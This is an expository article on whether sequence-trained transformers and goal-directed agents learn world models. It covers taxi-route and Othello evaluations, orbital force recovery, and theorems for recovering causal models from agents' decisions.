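### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi trips into sequences that list the origin, the destination and every turn, such as "east" or "north". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained three transformers to predict the next turn. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes found after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

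Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and for new trips the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time. But checking one turn at a time is a weak test of whether the network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, can make an illegal move only when a column is full. Fewer than 1% of possible boards have a full column, so the model scores almost perfectly when its moves are checked one at a time.

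They therefore propose two measures that look further ahead. Sequence compression compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so both should allow the same continuations. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route and check that the network gives every turn in them a probability above 1% when the continuation follows the other route. The pair fails if any turn does not meet this threshold.

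Sequence distinction compares routes that lead to different states. Suppose drivers at corners P and Q can both go east, but only the driver from P can then turn north. "East, north" is one of the shortest continuations that separate the corners, and a test of the next turn alone would miss the difference. Distinction recall is the share of these separating continuations that the network accepts after a route to P and rejects after a route to Q. Distinction precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that are possible from P but not from Q.

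In the practical test, the researchers forced the network to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with a random legal turn and let it continue. This is an intervention because it sets the turn from outside the network. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Location decoded | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
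|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Checking whether the next turn was legal did not reveal the failures, because all three networks scored 100% after rounding. The probe was little better, since it could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time even in networks that became useless after a few detours.

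Compression is the only measure in the table that ranks all three networks in the order of their success with 1% detours. Decoding and distinction recall both place the network trained with traffic slightly above the one trained on plain shortest routes. The success order was the same in another test, which drew origins and destinations evenly from the whole map. About 80% of routes were valid for the random-walk network, 75% for the shortest-route network and 65% for the one with traffic. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, though, and a random ranking would be right one time in six. When the detours used the network's least likely legal turn instead of a random one, the two weaker networks were almost tied, at 66% and 64%.

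The random-walk network's compression score of 50% also made it look worse than it was, while its perfect distinction recall was closer to its performance on detours. This may be because the compression test is so strict. The network's robustness may not come only from a better map, since it trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route network, and random walks contain many of the odd turns that detours create.

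### The rebuilt map and the Othello detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm starts with the true intersections and uses true streets wherever it can. When a route makes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds a new street, choosing the one that keeps as many of the following turns valid as possible. Even with this help, the map from the random-walk network contained streets that leave in one direction and run in another, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

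To test whether random errors could explain the network's inaccurate map, the researchers corrupted valid routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not random errors in otherwise correct directions.

They then applied the same measures to the two versions of Othello-GPT, which allows a comparison with Li and colleagues' results on the same networks:

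| Measure | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Top move illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares decoded wrongly, best layer | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression | 0% | 98% |
| Distinction recall | 27% | 100% |
| Fully legal games with no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games with 10% detours | 5% | 97% |

The version of the network trained on random games scores better on every measure, but some measures show the other version's weakness more clearly than others. A probe that is right about 90% of squares gives a user little warning that the network can almost never finish a legal game after a few unexpected moves. The rate of illegal moves is more informative than it looks, because if errors were independent, a rate of 5.17% would leave only 4% of 60-move games without an illegal move.

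*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the taxi data to compare four ways of training a transformer. It reports next-turn legality, compression and robustness to detours for each network, and it too treats next-turn accuracy as a limited guide to the map. The network that also learned to predict its own next internal state had the best compression, 0.71, and its rebuilt map was visibly more consistent with the real streets.

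### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict a physical system well without using the laws behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions.

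The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. If a planet were twice as far from its sun, the true force would fall to a quarter, but this formula predicts no change. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

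This is weaker evidence about the original network than the formulas make it seem. Predicting positions doesn't require knowing the forces, and Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them. The comparison model also had an easier task, because it didn't have to infer the state from past positions. Further training tests what a network learns from new data, which depends partly on the training method.

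Vafa and colleagues therefore also used a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each state, train the network on a few examples, and check its predictions on other inputs. A network that relies on the true state should give the same label to inputs with the same state and often different labels to inputs with different states. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84.

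This result is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT because the two experiments test different uses of the board. The edits show that a network can use its representation of the board to choose legal moves, while the inductive bias probe shows that a similar network doesn't readily use it for something new. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Training on legal moves does little to make a network distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

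The probe's scores predicted success on new tasks. Othello networks with better scores more easily learned to identify which colour had more discs, or which half of the board held more black discs.

### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

These experiments search a network for a world model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead start from behavior and conclude that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes good decisions after almost any change in its surroundings. A researcher can recover this model from the agent's decisions alone.

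The agent observes some variables and makes a decision, which receives a score called the utility. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The theorem assumes that:

- the variables include all common causes, and each has a finite number of values;
- the decision affects the utility but none of the variables that influence it, as when a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change the disease;
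- the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed;
- the researcher knows the utility function;
- the agent knows what has changed, and its regret is at most δ after every local intervention and every random mixture of such interventions.

A local intervention changes a variable using a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. If δ is 0, then in almost all environments the agent's policies determine the whole causal graph over the variables that influence the utility, and all its probabilities. The exceptions require finely balanced numbers. For example, a cause might alter only the spread of an outcome when the utility depends only on its average.

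The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor decides whether to give patients a painkiller. Giving it scores 1 if the patient has an inflammation and 0 otherwise, and withholding it always scores 0.4. An infection may cause the inflammation, but the researcher can't observe either condition. When every patient has the infection, the chance of inflammation is p, so giving the painkiller scores p on average.

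The researcher can find p, the chance of inflammation with the infection, by mixing two interventions. With probability q, a patient is given the infection, and otherwise someone removes the inflammation. Giving the painkiller then has an expected score of qp, so the best decision changes where qp = 0.4. If the doctor starts giving the painkiller at q = 0.5, the researcher can conclude that p = 0.8. A similar mixture gives the chance of inflammation without the infection. If that chance is 0.3 rather than 0.8, the infection must affect the inflammation, and the graph needs an arrow from the infection to the inflammation.

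### What happens to weak arrows

An agent with some regret may change its decision a little too early or too late. If δ is 0.05, the doctor can switch at any point where qp is between 0.35 and 0.45. A switch at q = 0.5 then only shows that p is between 0.70 and 0.90. For small δ, Richens and Everitt prove that the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to δ.

They include an arrow only if the possible ranges with and without the cause don't overlap. The table applies this rule to the doctor, assuming a switch at exactly the best point in each case:

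| True chance of inflammation without the infection | Range the researcher can establish | Range with the infection | Arrow recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% to 36% | 70% to 90% | Yes |
| 75% | 66% to 84% | 70% to 90% | No |

The recovered graph therefore contains no false arrows, and any arrow it lacks has an effect of about the same order as δ or smaller. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) and the structural intervention distance (SID) still count each missing arrow, as they did with the weak arrow in Garant and Jensen's example, so a graph recovered from a low-regret agent could score poorly on both. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a model with small errors in its probabilities is enough to find policies with small regret. For an agent that uses the model to choose policies, a distributional measure is a better guide than a count of arrows.

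An effect can also be hard to recover because it matters little to the agent's goal. If the painkiller scored 0.45 with inflammation and 0.35 without it, neither decision could score more than 0.05 below the better one. An agent with that much regret could choose at random, and we could learn nothing about the infection from its decisions.

The strongest assumption in Richens and Everitt's theorem is that the agent does well after every local intervention on every relevant variable. Real agents cope with some changes and fail on others. Richens and Everitt expect such agents to reveal part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't identify which part.

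### Agents that pursue many goals

The 2024 theorem excludes agents that act on their surroundings, as most agents do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers them. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the world model is the table of all these transition probabilities.

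The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A researcher can then estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate again comes from the agent's choices. For example, the researcher can let the agent choose between two goals for 100 attempts at an action, either that an outcome occurs more than k times or that it occurs at most k times. If the agent's preference switches at about k = 30, the estimated probability of the outcome is about 30%.

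With δ = 0.1, the bound allows these errors:

| True probability | Goals of up to 51 steps | Goals of up to 501 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 10% | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

Rare transitions have smaller absolute errors but larger errors relative to their probability. An agent that handles 51-step goals may not have learned that a transition with a 1% probability exists. If that rare outcome is a serious accident, the recovered model's average error would hide the omission.

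The bound gives no information for single-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could recover the probabilities from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such agents can choose perfectly without them. Reaching one destination counts as a single-step goal here, however many turns it takes, which helps explain how the taxi networks could plan good routes with such a poor map. The networks were also competent only on trips that resembled their training data.

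The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal depth at which average regret stayed low. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee for agents with uneven competence. The guarantee covers one transition at a time and requires good performance only on goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone.

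Recovering the transition probabilities doesn't reveal every causal relation. Suppose the state consists of X and Y, and X influences Y within the same time step. The probabilities of the next X and Y after each action are almost always compatible with an arrow in either direction. An agent can pursue any goal perfectly without knowing which direction is right, because it only needs to predict the effects of its own actions. If someone else sets X, the agent needs to know the direction to predict what happens to Y. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

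### Causal-graph scores for world models

The Othello, taxi-route and orbital studies don't report SHD, SID or an adjustment identification distance (AID), partly because their world models are not causal graphs over a fixed set of variables. An evaluator could count the false edges in a street map, but each edge is a possible move between states. SID and AID count the mistakes someone would make by using a graph to choose adjustment sets for observational data. Someone with a model of states and transitions would normally simulate the intervention instead, so error in the predicted transitions is a more natural measure.

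Richens and Everitt come closest to scoring one recovered model by both structural and interventional distance. They simulated agents in 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, X and Y, and used the agents' decisions to recover the arrow between them and their joint probabilities. When the agents' regret was at most 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the recovered graph was right about 90% of the time. Errors in both the graph and the probabilities rose with regret.

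If every wrong graph had a reversed arrow, that result would correspond to an average SHD of 0.1 and an average SID of 0.2, because a reversed arrow between two variables makes both effects wrong. With only two variables, SHD and SID can't rank two recovered graphs in opposite orders. Testing whether they would for world models requires agents in larger environments, where one reversed arrow can make many more effects wrong than another.
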